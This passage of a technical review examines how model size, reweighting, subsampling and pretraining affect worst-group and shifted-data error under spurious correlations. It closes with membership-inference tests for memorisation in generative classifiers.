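Relying on the shortcut requires a smaller total weight norm when the minority group is small and the core feature is noisy. The actual max-margin solution can mix the two features, so these totals only indicate which feature training tends to favour.

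Sagawa and colleagues prove a version that covers every mixture. A model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds if there are at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one, the core feature has a standard deviation of at least 1, and the spurious feature is almost free of noise. With no noise features, reweighted training can bring this error below one quarter. That ratio of majority to minority examples is far more extreme than the 9 to 1 of the artificial data, so the theorem establishes that the mechanism can occur, but it can't be used to predict how large the effect is on photographs. In real data, the core feature may also be harder to learn because it is complicated rather than noisy, a case Sagawa and colleagues leave open.

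### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting fails in large models because the max-margin solution depends only on the requirement that every margin reach 1, which multiplying an example's loss by 20 does not change. Small models can't fit every label, so their remaining errors on the minority still add heavily to the reweighted loss, and learning a rule that works for both groups reduces those errors.

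Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This changes the max-margin solution because the discarded examples no longer constrain it. In the example, keeping only 100 of the 900 majority examples lowers the core rule's objective value from 463 to about 93, while the shortcut's is now 200.

Sagawa and colleagues subsampled CelebA, keeping just 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small reweighted network. With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures. But ordinary training on all the images had reached an average error of 4.6%, so the gain in the worst group came with a considerably higher average error. Subsampling also requires group labels, which developers will not have if they do not know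 the spurious feature.

Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, can also prevent memorisation. It lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. It did not fix ordinary training, where using the shortcut lowers the average loss even if the model memorises nothing. The losses of Puli and colleagues are another option, since they change which solution training approaches without discarding data or needing group labels.

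Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, give a more general reason to avoid fitting every label. They study invariance, the requirement that some property of a classifier stay the same across environments. For instance, a tumour detector might have to miss the same fraction of tumours at every hospital. Developers often try to achieve this by penalising differences between environments during training. But a model that fits every label makes no training errors at any hospital, so a penalty on differences in training error is zero and has no effect.

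Their theorem covers more than such penalties. In a simple setting, any learning rule that fits all the training labels, by however small a margin, fails to be invariant. They also present an algorithm that leaves some labels unfitted, prove that it succeeds in the same setting, and check their results on simulated data and Waterbirds. Because the theorem concerns the fit and not the loss, it would seem to apply in that setting to a generative classifier that labelled every training example correctly.

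### Shifts under which extra parameters help

Other theorems support the opposite conclusion about size. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) analyse a model that predicts a number from random features. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction but not how the label depends on them.

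In their simplest case, ordinary linear regression with more examples than inputs, the error is proportional to the average of r/λ over all directions, where λ is the variance of the training inputs in a direction and r is the variance of the test inputs. Suppose the training variance is 1.5 in half of the directions and 0.5 in the other half. Without a shift, the average is 1. If the two halves swap variances at test time, the average becomes (0.5/1.5 + 1.5/0.5)/2, or 1.67. The error rises by two thirds because the test inputs now vary most in the directions about which training provided the least information.

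The error of a random-feature model peaks when it has just enough features to fit every training label, then falls as more are added. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that beyond this peak, without regularisation and with inputs of the same overall scale, adding features never increases the error on shifted data or widens the gap between the errors under a harder and an easier shift.

As the model grows, its error on shifted data stays a linear function of its error on familiar data, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts. Larger models move along a line, as the ordinary classifiers tested by Taori and colleagues did. The gap narrows because both errors fall, so the narrowing is not effective robustness.

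The effect of model size on error also depends on which data the developer uses to set the regularisation strength. With shifted data, error appears to fall steadily as the model grows. With familiar data, which is the normal choice in practice, error can still rise over a range of sizes when the shift is hard. The two choices converge as the model becomes very large.

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) allow a non-linear relation between input and label in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They model the shift by adding a random change to each input, independent of that input. Their example is predicting men's weight from their height in a country where men are taller but the relation between height and weight is the same.

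They show that a model can fit noisy labels and become nearly perfect on familiar data, while its error on shifted data stays above a positive bound. With p inputs and m random features, the bound is proportional to

σ²τ ( p/m + t ),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, τ the strength of the shift, and t the share of the inputs' variance that lies in their many weak directions. For p = 1,000, increasing m from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the first term in brackets from 1 to 0.1. It does nothing to t, so extra features help only up to a point.

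Averaging the predictions of several models with different random features has a similar benefit, which disappears when each model is already very wide. Hao and colleagues confirmed both effects in simulations with 40 training examples. They contrast these shifts with adversarial perturbations, because earlier theoretical work found that extra parameters make models more vulnerable to such perturbations. An attacker fits the perturbation to what the model has memorised, whereas a shift such as a change in the population's height is unrelated to what the model has memorised.

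*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also distinguishes the few strong directions that carry most of the signal from the many weak ones. Extra parameters let a model tolerate larger shifts in the weak directions but don't affect its robustness in the strong ones. The background of a photograph is probably closer to a strong direction, since it affects so much of the image.

### Larger pretrained networks

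Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested the effect of size in practical networks, using ordinary training and no group labels. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, and trained each until it fitted nearly all the training labels. The tasks were Waterbirds, two versions of CelebA, and MultiNLI, where the spurious feature was a negation word such as "never".

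Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on it in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. For example, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA, or for any network that started from random weights.

These findings do not contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who saw worst-group error rise with model size only under reweighting. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with ordinary training, worst-group error stayed near 50% for models with more than 1,000 features.

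Pretraining may make size useful by improving the core features. A larger pretrained network probably represents birds more accurately, which corresponds to a less noisy core feature in the cost calculation. A network trained from scratch learns about birds only from 4,795 photographs, 56 of which show waterbirds on land, and adding parameters gives it no more information. This explanation is an inference, and the experiments do not separate the size of a pretrained network from the quality of its features. The results include average and worst-group error but not effective robustness.

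This difference matters for the size controls in Li and colleagues' study of five benchmarks. They found no gain from larger ResNets on Waterbirds, but they trained those networks from random weights, and Pham and colleagues also found no gain from size in that setting. A large pretrained ResNet would have been a harder baseline for the generative classifier to beat. Even so, size alone is a weak remedy. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% with ordinary training, while earlier work reports 84.6% with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group.

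### What separates the two sides

| Study | Shift | Features | Training | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Label and spurious feature pair differently | Random or learned | Reweighted | Worst group does worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Same | Random or learned | Subsampled | Worst group does better |
| Pham and colleagues | Same | Pretrained | Ordinary | Worst group does better or stays level |
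| Pham and colleagues | Same | Learned from scratch | Ordinary | No clear effect |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Variance of inputs changes | Random | Unregularised | Shifted error falls or stays level |
| Hao and colleagues | Independent change to inputs | Random | Unregularised | Shifted error falls to a floor |

Theorems on both sides use random features, so random features cannot explain the disagreement. The theorems differ mainly in the type of shift. Tripuraneni et al. and Hao et al. keep p(y|x) fixed, so the best prediction for any complete input is the same before and after the shift. Their results therefore concern a model's errors in estimating a stable relation between the whole input and the label. A single feature can still become less informative. For example, grass would be a weaker sign of a cow if more photographs showed camels on grass. In Sagawa et al.'s theorem, by contrast,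 the core feature is noisy, so the most probable label for a given input can change when the minority group becomes more common.

### How much a generative model has to fit

The number of parameters a model needs to fit its training data depends on how much it has to fit. Waterbirds has 4,795 training labels, so a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters has about 5,400 parameters per label. The diffusion classifier must model the images, which it receives as 4,096 numbers each, so its 395 million parameters amount to only about 20 per number in the training set. It is 15 times larger than the ResNet but has far less spare capacity relative to its task.

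This makes it harder for the model to fit the training set while ignoring what birds look like, but it does not ensure that the model links the bird to the label, because that link adds so little to the likelihood. Twenty parameters per number may also be enough to store many of the images. A diffusion model that has stored a training image and recognises a noisy version of it can subtract the original to recover the noise exactly. On a finite training set, memorising every image therefore gives a lower loss than learning the general distribution.

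A generative classifier that memorised everything would behave like a nearest-neighbour method. Suppose it spreads the probability of each class in narrow Gaussian bumps of width h around that class's n_y training images:

p(x|y) ∝ (1/n_y) Σ_i exp( −‖x − x_i‖² / 2h² ).

When h is small, the closest image dominates each sum, so the classifier gives a new image the label of its closest training image. A waterbird on land might be closer to a landbird on similar land than to any of the 56 training waterbirds on land, because the background covers most of the image. Miller and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour methods followed the same accuracy trend as deep networks, so complete memorisation would probably not produce effective robustness.

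Real generative classifiers lie between these extremes. When Kasa and colleagues tested generative GPT-2 models on CivilComments, the large model did better on the worst group than the medium one. Each size was trained only once, so this suggests only that more parameters did not obviously make the generative model worse.

### Testing for memorisation

Membership inference measures memorisation by trying to tell whether a given example was in a model's training set. According to *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023), memorisation enables membership inference attacks on language models. Makroo et al. (2025) applied the method to generative text classifiers.

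The simplest attack flags a text as a training example if the model gives it a high likelihood. This has the same weakness as using likelihood to detect unfamiliar images, because repetitive or simple text can have a high likelihood whether or not the model was trained on it. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) describes two corrections, which compare the likelihood with a second model's likelihood or with the text's compressed size. Ren and colleagues and Serrà and colleagues proposed similar corrections for images.

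A generative classifier exposes more information to an attacker than a discriminative one, because it computes a likelihood from every word. If training on a comment raised the log-probability of each of its 100 words by 0.05, the whole comment would become e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. An attacker who can see these likelihoods could detect that increase even if the predicted label stayed the same. Modelling the inputs may therefore make privacy leaks more likely when the training texts are confidential.

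A successful attack would not show that the classifier relies on a shortcut, because the increase in likelihood might be equal under both labels and so cancel in the classification. A more direct test would compare a generative classifier's accuracy on minority examples from the training set with its accuracy on new minority examples. A large difference would mean that it had memorised the minority examples in the training set, as the large networks of Sagawa and colleagues did on CelebA.
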